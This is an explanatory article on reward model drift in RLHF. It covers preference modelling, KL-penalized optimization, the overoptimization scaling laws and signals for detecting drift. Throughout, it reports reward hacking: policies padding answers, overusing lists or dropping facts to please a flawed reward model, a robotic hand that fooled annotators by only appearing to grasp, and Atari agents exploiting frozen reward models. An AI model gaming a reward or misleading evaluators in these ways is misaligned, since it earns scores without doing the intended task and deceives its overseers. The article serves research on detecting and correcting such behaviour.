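# Detecting and correcting reward model drift as the trained policy shifts distribution

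## Reward models, policy optimization and what drift means here

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text plausibly, but not necessarily to answer questions well, and nobody has a formula for a good answer that a computer could apply. People can usually tell which of two answers they prefer, though. RLHF collects many such choices, fits a reward model to them that gives any answer a numerical score, and then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. In reinforcement learning, the system being trained is called the policy, which here is the language model, seen as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt.

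The reward model learns from one set of answers, but training is meant to change the answers the policy gives. After enough training, the policy writes text unlike anything the annotators compared, and the reward model's scores on that text may be very inaccurate. Reward model drift is the growth of the reward model's error on the policy's current answers, which can happen even when the reward model's weights stay fixed.

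### From comparisons to a score

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting the reward model and optimizing the policy, a cycle that developers repeat in practice. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) treats OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe, from March 2022, as canonical. That recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the pretrained model learns to imitate good answers that people have written to a range of prompts. The resulting model is a passable assistant and serves as the reference policy for the rest of training.

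Suppose the prompt is "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" and the reference policy writes two answers. Answer A explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of the drugs that lower it, and suggests asking a pharmacist. Answer B says only that a normal dose is fine. An annotator picks A. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses a similar medical pair to point out how little the label records. It does not show how much the annotator valued caution against brevity, or how the same person would choose between two longer answers.

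To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one answer winning depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Equal scores give a coin toss. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The reward model is a neural network that outputs r, and for each comparison it incurs the loss

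−ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

which is about 0.05 if the preferred answer leads by 3 and 1.31 if it trails by 1. Training lowers the average loss over all the comparisons. This amounts to logistic regression on score differences.

Because only differences enter the loss, adding 5 to the score of every answer to the ibuprofen prompt would not change the loss, so the scores have no natural zero. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) scored three public preference datasets with one open reward model. In one dataset, the preferred answers averaged 17.06 and the rejected ones 12.08; in another, the preferred answers averaged −4.23. This does not show that annotators in the lower-scoring dataset preferred worse answers than those rejected in the other. Similarly, a rising average score during training shows that the policy has found answers that the reward model scores higher,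 but not that people would prefer them.

### Training the policy against the score

In the last step the policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers rarely let it chase the score alone. The usual objective for an answer y is

r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the current policy gives to the answer, π₀(y) is the probability under the reference policy, and β sets the price of moving away. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy, or KL distance for short. Its unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit, and it is zero when the two policies agree. Zhao gives the penalty two jobs: it holds the policy near the region where the reward model has training data, and it limits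 how far the policy moves in pursuit of reward.

For a fixed reward model, this objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy times exp(r(y)/β). With only a few possible answers, one can compute this policy by hand.

Suppose the reference policy gives answer A half the time, answer B four times in ten, and one time in ten answer C, a long reply with headings and several paragraphs on healthy living. The annotators compared few answers like C. In the pairs they did compare, the longer answer tended to win, because the shorter one had left out some qualification, and so the reward model picked up length as a sign of quality. It scores A at 1, B at 0 and C at 2.5. Had anyone asked the annotators, they would have put C at 0.5. (The numbers are invented; the mechanism is Zhao's own example of a misleading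 correlation.)

| | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | KL distance (nats) | Mean reward-model score | Mean score by the annotators' standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 46% | 13% | 41% | 0.39 | 1.48 | 0.66 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 20% | 2% | 78% | 1.37 | 2.15 | 0.59 |

At first the policy improves, mostly by dropping B. Then the padded answer, C, increasingly replaces the good one, and quality falls while the score keeps rising. In this small example of reward model drift, the reward model overrates C by 2 points throughout, but its average overestimate on the policy's answers rises from 0.20 to 0.82 to 1.57 because C makes up a growing share of them.

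Real policies have too many possible answers to list, so developers approach the optimum in small steps with algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. KL distance then roughly measures how far the policy has moved. For scale, best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score, has a KL distance of ln n − (n − 1)/n. That is about 6 nats for the best of 1,000 answers and about 10 for the best of 60,000.

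KL distance is known to be an imperfect measure of how far a policy has shifted. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning requires far more KL distance than best-of-n sampling for a comparable amount of optimization, and they advise against using KL distance to compare the two methods. A policy can also pick up a harmless verbal habit that increases KL distance without affecting the score or the quality, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal while increasing KL distance only slightly.

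### Letting a large reward model play the human

A real training run lacks the last column of the table. Filling it in would mean paying people to judge many fresh answers at every stage of training, since the differences are often small. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by replacing the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work, whose scores they treated as the truth. The policy wrote pairs of answers, and this "gold" model labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The researchers made 100,000 comparisons this way, kept a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy against one of the small models and scored the same answers with the gold model, without using the gold scores to train the policy.

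Training maximizes a score called the proxy reward, which stands in for a standard called the gold reward. Neither has a natural zero, so Gao and colleagues shifted both to average 0 under the starting policy. They could then measure how far the two differ as KL distance grows, including the range where the proxy reward rises while the gold reward falls, which they call overoptimization.

The gold model is right by definition, so the set-up leaves out errors in human labels. Gao and colleagues name this as its main limitation, since they measure the gap between the reward model and the labels but not the gap between the labels and what people actually want. Casper and colleagues give a well-known example of the second gap. Annotators watched two-dimensional renderings of a robotic hand that was meant to grasp an object, and the hand learned to move between the object and the viewer so that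 it only looked as if it were grasping. A reward model that perfectly predicted those annotators' judgments would have given this behavior a high reward. Gao and colleagues also mention that reward models may closely resemble one another. If the gold and proxy models share mistakes, the experiment could make optimization look safer than it would be when judged by real people.

### Covariate shift and concept drift

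Much of the vocabulary for drift comes from data stream mining, where researchers have long studied models whose data change. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) defines a data stream as an endless sequence of inputs X and labels y, where the distribution p(X, y) behind each pair can change over time. It calls any such change "concept drift" and distinguishes virtual drift, a change in the input distribution p(X), from real drift, a change in p(y|X), which means the same input should now get a different label.

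Terminology for drift varies. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists covariate shift as a synonym for virtual drift and concept shift as a synonym for real drift, and "virtual" has had several incompatible meanings. For reward models, the clearest terms are "covariate shift" for a change in the answers while the standard for judging them stays the same, and "concept drift", in the narrow sense, for a change in that standard.

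*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difference with someone who reads property news while looking for a flat. When a new editor changes the style of the articles, the reader still wants the ones about flats. Later the reader buys a home, starts planning a holiday and becomes interested in the articles about holiday homes, although the articles themselves haven't changed.

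For a reward model, the input is a prompt with its answers, and the label is the preference that people would express. Policy training mainly causes covariate shift. Gao and colleagues report that optimized policies in the InstructGPT setting learned to write very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. This is covariate shift because people's preferences about length stayed the same while the answers moved to lengths where the reward model's rule of thumb no longer worked.

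Concept drift is rarer within a single run, but it occurs between runs. For example, an answer to "Which model are you?" that was correct for one model is wrong for its successor. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA reused most of an earlier model's RLHF data, but added newly collected preferences and updated the material on the model's identity and capabilities.

Covariate shift can cause errors because the comparisons do not fully determine the annotators' standard. A reward model that had learned the standard itself would apply it correctly anywhere. Zhao proves a general version of this point. If the training data include nothing from some region of inputs, two labelling rules can agree on all the data and disagree throughout that region, and no method that uses only the old data can be right about both. Answer C was close to such a region. Some covariate shifts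 do no damage. When the policy in the example stopped giving answer B, its answers changed but the reward model did not get worse.

A change in the answers can be detected without labels, as Cerqueira and colleagues say of virtual drift generally, whereas detecting a change in the standard normally takes labels. But a developer wants to know whether the reward model has become less accurate, and a change in the answers is only a hint of that.

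Streams also differ in how quickly they change. In sudden drift, the new distribution replaces the old one all at once, as when a factory swaps a sensor for one with a different calibration. In gradual drift, the two coexist for a while before the new one takes over. Many authors distinguish a third type, incremental drift, in which a single distribution moves through intermediate states, as when a sensor wears out. Policy training looks most like incremental drift, since each update changes the answers slightly, while new labelling instructions would change the standard suddenly. The benchmark by Cerqueira and colleagues covers abrupt and gradual drift but not incremental drift, so its rankings may not apply to reward models.

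RLHF also differs in two more fundamental ways from the setting Gama and colleagues describe. In their setting, a model predicts, receives the true label some time later, and updates, but during policy training no true label arrives unless somebody pays for one. They also assume that change comes unexpectedly from outside. In RLHF the training itself causes the change and pushes the policy towards high scores, including those that are high by mistake, whereas sensor wear is not driven towards readings that the model gets wrong.

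### Where learned reward models are used in 2026

Learned reward models now supply only part of the reward in post-training, which turns a pretrained model into a product. Alongside RLHF, Lambert lists reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical answer against the known solution or runs tests on code. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a third source, rubrics, whose written criteria a language-model judge applies one by one. Developers mix all of these. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports rule-based checkers for code and logic, a trained reward model for tasks without a checkable answer, and a rubric judge for research reports. The trained reward model is a generative language model that compares a response with a fixed reference.

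Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe shows where a learned reward is still useful. Chang and colleagues trained the model in eight stages and used RLHF in the last one to polish open-ended answers, which raised the win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%. They excluded prompts about complex instructions and tool use from this stage because the reward model could not score them reliably. They put RLHF last because a learned reward is, in their words, "especially vulnerable to reward hacking and drift". Reward hacking is behaviour that earns the score without doing what the developers intended. Starting RLHF late shortens the time that the policy spends optimizing against the learned reward.

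## How optimization makes the reward model wrong, and how fast

### Why more of the old data does not help

In the ibuprofen example, the reward model's mistake seems to come partly from having seen few padded answers. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers generally can't fix this kind of mistake by buying more comparisons of the reference policy's answers, even an unlimited number.

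Write L₀(θ) for the average loss of a reward model with weights θ on pairs of answers from the reference policy, and Lₜ(θ) for its average loss on pairs from the policy at training step t. Fitting the reward model to more and more old comparisons brings it towards the weights θ₀ that minimize L₀. But the developer now needs scores for the current policy's answers, and the best weights for those are the θₜ that minimize Lₜ. By the definition of a minimum,

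Lₜ(θ₀) ≥ Lₜ(θₜ)

The two sides are equal at the first step, when the two policies are the same, but they generally differ later. More old data then only brings the reward model closer to θ₀, so the estimate is inconsistent, meaning that it settles on the wrong value however much data it gets. Each policy update uses scores computed with the wrong weights, so the procedure can miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and training.

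Suppose annotators like answers of about 300 words, and the true score of an answer of x hundred words is −(x − 3)²/4. The reference policy writes answers of 100 or 200 words. Their true scores are −1 and −0.25, so annotators pick the longer one 68% of the time. The reward model can only score an answer as wx, where w is a learned weight. With enough comparisons it learns w = 0.75, which reproduces the 68% exactly. Training then moves the policy to answers of 400 and 500 words, where annotators pick the longer one only 32% of the time, but the reward model still predicts 68%. Its average log loss on the new pairs is 0.90. Predicting 50% for every pair would give 0.69, and the best weight for these pairs, −0.75, would give 0.63. Collecting more comparisons of the short answers would not correct the error, because the weight that fits them best is still 0.75.

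This failure happens because no single w matches the annotators' standard at every length. The reward model is misspecified, meaning that the annotators' standard is outside the set of functions it can express. Ackermann and colleagues assume misspecification. Without it, the inequality above still holds, but the two sides can be equal at every step. Suppose the reward model also had a weight on the square of length, and the reference policy sometimes wrote 300-word answers. The old comparisons would then determine both weights (1.5 for length and −0.25 for its square), and the reward model would correctly score 400-word answers above 500-word answers without having been trained on either length.

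*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves a general result of this kind. Minimizing the comparison loss, the usual way to fit a reward model, is a form of maximum likelihood estimation. If the model is well specified and some regularity conditions hold, the error on the new inputs shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of old examples. In the worst case, no method that uses only the old examples improves on this by more than a constant factor.

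A larger shift still requires more data. One of their examples is logistic regression, the same kind of model as Bradley–Terry, with k input features. They move the new inputs a distance r away from the old ones, in a direction that has no effect on the label, and the bound on the error is proportional to (k + r²)/n. With 100 features, a shift of 30 requires ten times as many old examples as no shift to keep the same bound, because the irrelevance of that direction has to be learned from the old data. Errors also grow with distance in the length example. An error of 0.1 in each of the two gaps that the old data measure (from 100 to 200 words and from 200 to 300) can become an error of 0.5 in the gap between 400 and 500. If the old answers had only two lengths, the two weights could not have been estimated separately, which is the situation in Zhao's proof.

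Researchers disagree about whether real reward models are well specified. Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models come close, since they can express almost any function. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the human standard generally lies outside what a reward model can express. Neither paper tests the question on human preferences. Even a large model may be misspecified, because people who disagree with one another need not fit any single Bradley–Terry score. The guarantee also starts only when the number of examples passes a threshold that grows as a power of the number of parameters, and a reward model may have a billion weights but only a hundred thousand comparisons. A network that can express the annotators' standard might therefore still learn from the old answers that longer is better.

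Ackermann and colleagues demonstrate the effect in a toy problem. They replaced answers with points in a square, gave the points a bumpy true reward, and used a reward model with only four hidden units. As the policy moved, the reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs drawn from the current policy fell quickly, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. Refitting the reward model to reweighted old comparisons let the policy improve again.

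### Training selects the overrated answers

The argument so far applies to any model whose inputs change. Policy training also adds a bias, because it favors answers with high scores, and overrated answers tend to have high scores.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) defines the reward model's error on an answer as e = r̂ − r*, where r̂ is the reward model's score and r* is the target reward. It also allows the prompts in the preference data to differ from those used to evaluate the policy, so the inputs can shift even if the policy has not changed.

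When the prompts are fixed, only the selection effect remains. The exact optimum described earlier multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r̂/β). Since r̂ = r* + e, this factor is exp(r*/β) times exp(e/β), so overrating an answer by 1 raises its probability by the same factor as a true improvement of 1.

Differentiating shows how fast the errors build up. As 1/β increases, which means that the penalty for leaving the reference policy weakens, the averages over the policy's answers to a prompt change at these rates:

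rate of change of the average error = Cov(e, r̂) = Var(e) + Cov(e, r*)

rate of change of the average true reward = Cov(r*, r̂)

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the average error grows at a rate equal to the variance of the errors. A reward model whose errors cancel out on the reference policy's answers therefore begins to overestimate as soon as optimization starts. The true reward falls when, among the answers the policy now gives, the higher-scoring ones tend to be worse. In the ibuprofen example, the covariance between the score and the annotators' standard is 0.21 under the reference policy, −0.01 at β = 1 and −0.09 at β = 0.5, so quality peaked just before β fell to 1.

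The reward model also causes its own inputs to change. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change caused by an algorithm's own predictions or behaviour. In its example, a content recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can do better by predicting more accurately or by changing which users it serves. The paper is mainly about how some ways of training could give a learner an incentive to change its users. Fitting a reward model to a fixed set of comparisons creates no such incentive, but the model's inputs still shift because the policy is trained to raise the model's scores.

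Researchers study this feedback loop more formally as performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, writes D(θ) for the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and describes a cycle in which developers fit a model and deploying it shifts the data. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) applies the idea to RLHF, where D(θ) is the distribution of answers from a policy trained against the reward model. It calls a reward model performatively stable if retraining on those answers gives back the same reward model. This is desirable because a stable reward model is still the best available fit after the policy has optimized against it.

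A theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges quickly to a stable model under three conditions, one of which is that a small change in the model changes its inputs only slightly. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* points out that policy optimization generally violates this condition. For example, suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and β = 0.05. If the reward model scores the first answer 0.1 higher than the second, the optimal policy gives the first answer 88% of the time. If retraining makes it score 0.1 lower instead, that share drops to 12%. When the condition is violated, the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence, although retraining may still converge in practice.

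### An early demonstration in Atari games

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) illustrates reward hacking with an experiment on Atari games. These games are convenient because they keep a true score, which researchers can hide from the agent during training and use afterwards to measure how well it played.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained a reward model on comparisons between clips of play about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program chose the preferred clip using the true game score, which avoided human labelling error. Labelling normally continued throughout training, which let the reward model keep learning from the agent's latest play. The full schedule had 500 comparisons at the start and 6,300 later.

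To test the reward model itself, Ibarz and colleagues froze the one from the best run in each of nine games and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than normally trained agents in any game, although a fully trained reward model should make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it found loopholes in the reward model, and the model's score kept rising while the game score collapsed.

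One agent had already learned to play well from each frozen reward model, and in most games the model's scores matched the true score reasonably well on that agent's behaviour. The new agent reached other situations, which nobody was labelling. When labelling continued during training, annotators could rate an exploit lower as soon as it became common in the agent's play. Game scores sometimes dropped temporarily in those runs too, especially with noisy labels, but Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen.

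The experiment is small. The published curves show one run per game, and the three games where the reward model failed were the ones the researchers had added because they are hard to explore. But it shows that a reward model can be good enough to train one agent and fail badly with the next, even when every label is correct.

Leike and colleagues concluded that a reward model should be accurate on behaviour the agent has not yet tried, so that it can encourage good strategies and discourage bad ones. They knew of no principled way to achieve this. They also noted that an agent in an environment can give the reward model a misleading input only by finding actions that produce it. A language model has more freedom, because the text it writes goes directly to the reward model.

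### Which errors make the true reward fall

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four effects, and Gao and colleagues used their categories to interpret the experiment with a "gold" reward model described earlier.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with a given proxy reward, the average gold reward is

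proxy reward × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the two variances are equal, an answer with a proxy reward of 4 has an average gold reward of 2. Half of the gain is luck and half is real, so gold reward keeps rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues prove this for normal noise, and approximately for noise within a narrow range. Since their gold rewards did fall, they concluded that the noise must have had some other shape or that another effect lowered the gold reward.

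Rare, large errors can make gold reward fall. Suppose that gold reward is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that a bug adds 20 points to the reward model's score for one answer in a thousand, regardless of quality. With best-of-100 sampling, the sample usually contains no such answer, and the winner's gold reward averages about 2.3. With best-of-2,000 sampling, the sample usually contains at least one, a bugged answer then wins, and the average drops to about 0.9. The average cannot drop below 0, because independent errors are no more likely to affect bad answers than good ones. For the exact KL-penalized optimum, independent errors do not make gold reward fall, because the covariance between score and gold reward equals the variance of gold reward, which is never negative.

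Gold reward can fall below its starting point only if the errors favour worse answers. In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that held in the training data stops holding outside it, as with the preference for long answers in the ibuprofen example. Gao and colleagues expect this effect to be the main cause of the falls in their experiment. It is also the one that matches Ackermann and colleagues' argument, because it arises when the policy moves to answers where the old fit is wrong.

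The remaining two effects play a smaller part in their account. Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality only because both share a cause. For instance, informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. Gao and colleagues expect this to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the proxy. They judged their models too weak to do this and warned that their results may not hold for models that can.

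### Where the gold reward peaks

Gao and colleagues also measured how fast the proxy and gold rewards diverge. Their 2022 results are dated, but later work still starts from their formulas. In the main experiment, they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against reward models of different sizes, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning with no KL penalty.

The formulas use the square root of KL distance, d = √KL. Gold reward starts at 0 and follows

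R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where log is the natural logarithm. Here α and β are constants fitted to the gold scores, and β has nothing to do with the penalty of the same name. Roughly speaking, α is the rate at which early optimization pays off and β determines how quickly the returns diminish and turn negative. Gao and colleagues connect β mostly with extremal Goodhart. They read regressional Goodhart from the difference between α and the steeper slope of the proxy reward, which grows roughly in proportion to d.

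The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is α − 2βd, so gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and it is back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d. The peak is therefore at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

and the gold reward there is β times d. It returns to zero at exp(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out.

With α = 1 and β = 0.35, chosen only for illustration, the law for reinforcement learning gives these values:

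| d | KL distance (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.06 |
| 6.4 | 41 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.94 |
| 17.4 | 303 | 0 |

The policy reaches 92% of its peak gold reward by a KL distance of 16 nats and gains the rest over the next 25. Without a penalty, KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If a run with these constants reached d = 3.2 after 500 steps, its gold reward would peak at about step 1,000.

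The best-of-n law is particularly well supported, because Gao and colleagues chose its form from data up to n = 1,000 and it still held when they tested it at n = 60,000. The law for reinforcement learning fits less well at the start because its slope is infinite at d = 0, which cannot be right. Adding a KL penalty made the gold reward settle earlier, much as if the run had been stopped early, but did not raise it at a given KL distance.

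Larger reward models had a smaller β, while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed with reward model size. In the example, lowering β from 0.35 to 0.30 moves the peak from a KL distance of 41 to 106 and raises the best gold reward from 2.2 to 3.1. Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL distance as one with 1.2 billion, though the researchers tested only those two sizes.

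More preference data also improved all the reward models once they had about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, they barely beat chance. Training four times on the same comparisons left the gold reward unchanged, but training on four times as many improved it substantially. This is compatible with Ackermann and colleagues' argument, because more old data brings the reward model closer to its best fit on the old answers, which can be a large improvement even if some error on new answers always remains. Gao and colleagues did not find a simple formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

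### How much optimization a set of labels supports

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed such a formula for the gain in gold reward. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of K and log M limits the gain from optimization. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization cannot bring a larger gain and risks overoptimization.

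Their theory treats the gold rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws is on average about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. A budget of K nats allows a policy to be about as selective as picking the best of eᴷ answers, so its gain is at most σ√(2K). The labels set a separate limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and, under the independence assumption, carry no information about any others. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the policy has about 2pM known candidates to choose from. Together these give

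gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Aouad and colleagues also show that some datasets and reward models achieve a gain of this order, even with noisy labels.

Extra labels help only a little because the KL budget they can support grows with the logarithm of their number. Ten times as many comparisons add log 10, or about 2.3 nats, to that budget. Going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises √log M from 3.39 to 3.72, so the best achievable gain grows by only about 10%.

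Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a fixed language model, paired them up, and had the gold model choose between the answers in each pair, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered just two prompts. They then optimized against each reward model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, using best-of-n sampling up to n = 8,192, a KL distance of about 8 nats, and recorded the highest gold reward reached at any n.

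This peak followed √log M closely. For the smallest reward model, a line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation (R² = 0.992), compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. For the larger reward models, the line in √log M explained 98.9% and 97.2%. The results were nearly the same when the researchers replaced best-of-n sampling with exponential tilting, which reweights sampled answers by their scores to approximate the KL-penalized optimum. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, the variation explained dropped to between 94.7% and 96.3%.

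These figures show clearly that returns to labels diminish very fast, but they are weaker evidence for the exact formula. Each fit uses only ten reward models and leaves both the slope and the intercept free. Over the range tested, √log M only goes from 2.5 to 3.6, and log M is almost a linear function of √log M there. A linear fit in log M reached 99.0% in the first comparison, and with noisy labels it did slightly better than √log M for the smallest reward models. For the two larger sizes with noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured √log M.

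The KL budget of about log M comes from the theory. In their experiment, Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of the peak against M, not the KL distance at which it occurred. They also did not train a policy with reinforcement learning, which needs far more KL distance than best-of-n sampling. Gao and colleagues trained their reward models on 90,000 comparisons, for which log M is 11.4 nats. Stopping a PPO run at that KL distance might lose much of the available gain.

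The independence assumption is also unrealistic, since reward models are useful only because they generalize from the answers they have seen to similar ones. In the experiment, the reward models scored answers to prompts that were absent from their training data. The gold rewards plotted for individual prompts were not quite normally distributed either. The close fit therefore supports the law's general shape more than it supports the explanation behind it.

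### Using these laws during a live run

During a real training run, a developer can measure the KL distance and the proxy reward, but neither law can convert these into gold reward without α and β. Gao and colleagues needed gold scores to fit those constants, and the values changed with reward model size and the amount of data. Constants from one set-up may therefore not apply to another, and a small error in them matters a great deal, as the change in β from 0.35 to 0.30 showed.

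The law of Aouad and colleagues limits what a set of labels can achieve, but it does not show how close a particular run comes to that limit. A run could stay within its KL budget and still gain nothing, for example because the reward model learned poorly from its data. The law's constants also depend on the prompts and on how much answer quality varies, and estimating that variation requires gold scores.

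The proxy reward does not show where the peak is either, since it keeps rising afterward. Gao and colleagues also could not find a formula that fitted the proxy reward satisfactorily. Both laws describe averages over many prompts, so they could fail to show that a policy is exploiting the reward model on a few prompts while improving on most. The laws are also smooth curves, and Gao and colleagues thought a policy able to manipulate its reward model might cause abrupt changes that break the trend.

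Without a gold model, finding the peak requires audit labels, which are fresh preference labels on the policy's current answers. Even with these labels, the peak is hard to find because the curve is so flat. In the worked example, gold reward at a KL distance of 100 is still 87% of its maximum, so the labels would have to be precise enough to distinguish 1.94 from 2.24.

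## Signals that show the reward model losing accuracy

Audit labels show directly whether a reward model still ranks the policy's answers correctly, but people have to provide them. Training produces other signals with almost no extra work, such as how far the policy has moved and the scores and lengths of its answers. With more computation, a developer can also compare several reward models or check where new answers fall in a reward model's internal representation.

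The signals that need no new labels can show that something has changed, but new labels are needed to tell whether the reward model has become less accurate. In the earlier length example, the reward model learned from short answers that longer is better, although annotators preferred about 300 words. If they had preferred longer answers without limit, they could have given the same labels on the short answers. Every signal computed without new labels would then have been the same, but the reward model would have been right about the long answers.

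### KL distance

The KL penalty already requires the log ratio ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) for each sampled answer, so averaging these ratios to estimate KL distance takes almost no extra computation. However, the average is noisy and can be negative even though the true distance cannot. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) instead averages half the squared log ratio, which is never negative.

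This substitute is accurate only when the KL divergence is small. If the log ratios are normally distributed and the true divergence is K, the substitute averages K + K²/2. That is 0.01005 for a single token with K = 0.01, but 60 for a whole answer with K = 10. Applying the substitute to each token and adding up the results is therefore safer. KL figures from runs that used different estimators may not be comparable.

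KL distance also does not distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. Suppose that one in a hundred of the reference policy's answers has some feature, and that training gives every answer this feature and changes nothing else. The KL distance is then ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, whether the feature is a useful safety warning or an empty compliment. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

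The average KL distance can also hide a change that affects only a few prompts. If the policy moves 5 nats on one prompt in a hundred and doesn't change on the rest, the average is 0.05 nats. Reporting KL distance separately for each type of prompt makes such changes easier to see.

### Scores, length and format

The mean score is the least informative score statistic because training raises it whether or not the policy improves. Scores have no natural zero, so a change in the mix of prompts can also move the mean even when the policy stays the same. Comparisons of the mean should therefore use the same prompts each time.

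The spread of scores among answers to the same prompt shows how strongly the reward model distinguishes between them. It shrinks when the policy starts giving nearly identical answers, but a small spread does not imply poor accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) constructs a reward model by shrinking the differences between answers' ground-truth rewards while keeping their order. This model ranks every pair correctly, but its scores have little spread.

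The upper tail of the scores is more useful because reward models have few labelled examples there. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* notes that reward models are poorly calibrated at high scores, and that an early use of iterated RLHF was meant to fix this. To track the tail, a developer can find the score that only 1% of the labelled answers exceed, then measure the share of the policy's answers that exceed it. If that share reaches 40%, the reward model is scoring much of the policy's output in a range where it had little data.

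The upper tail can also reveal rare errors that barely affect the mean. In the earlier example, a bug that adds 20 points to one answer in a thousand raises the mean by only 0.02, but the affected answers are among the highest scoring. However, good answers also appear in the upper tail, and an exploit that raises scores from low to average does not show up there.

Counting words, headings or bulleted lists is just as easy, and it shows what the policy has started doing. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared these counts in the policies' answers with those in the labelled data. In their data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After RLHF, several policies used lists in roughly 50% of their answers. The reward models favoured lists even though the labels had shown no preference for them.

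An increase in list use would be easy to miss in the KL distance. If the reference policy used lists in 8% of its answers, raising that share to 50% requires only about 0.6 nats of KL.

Summaries can become longer or shorter depending on the task, so a check that looks only for growing length can miss the problem. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy to summarize online posts, the summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When they instead rewarded factual consistency with a news article, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

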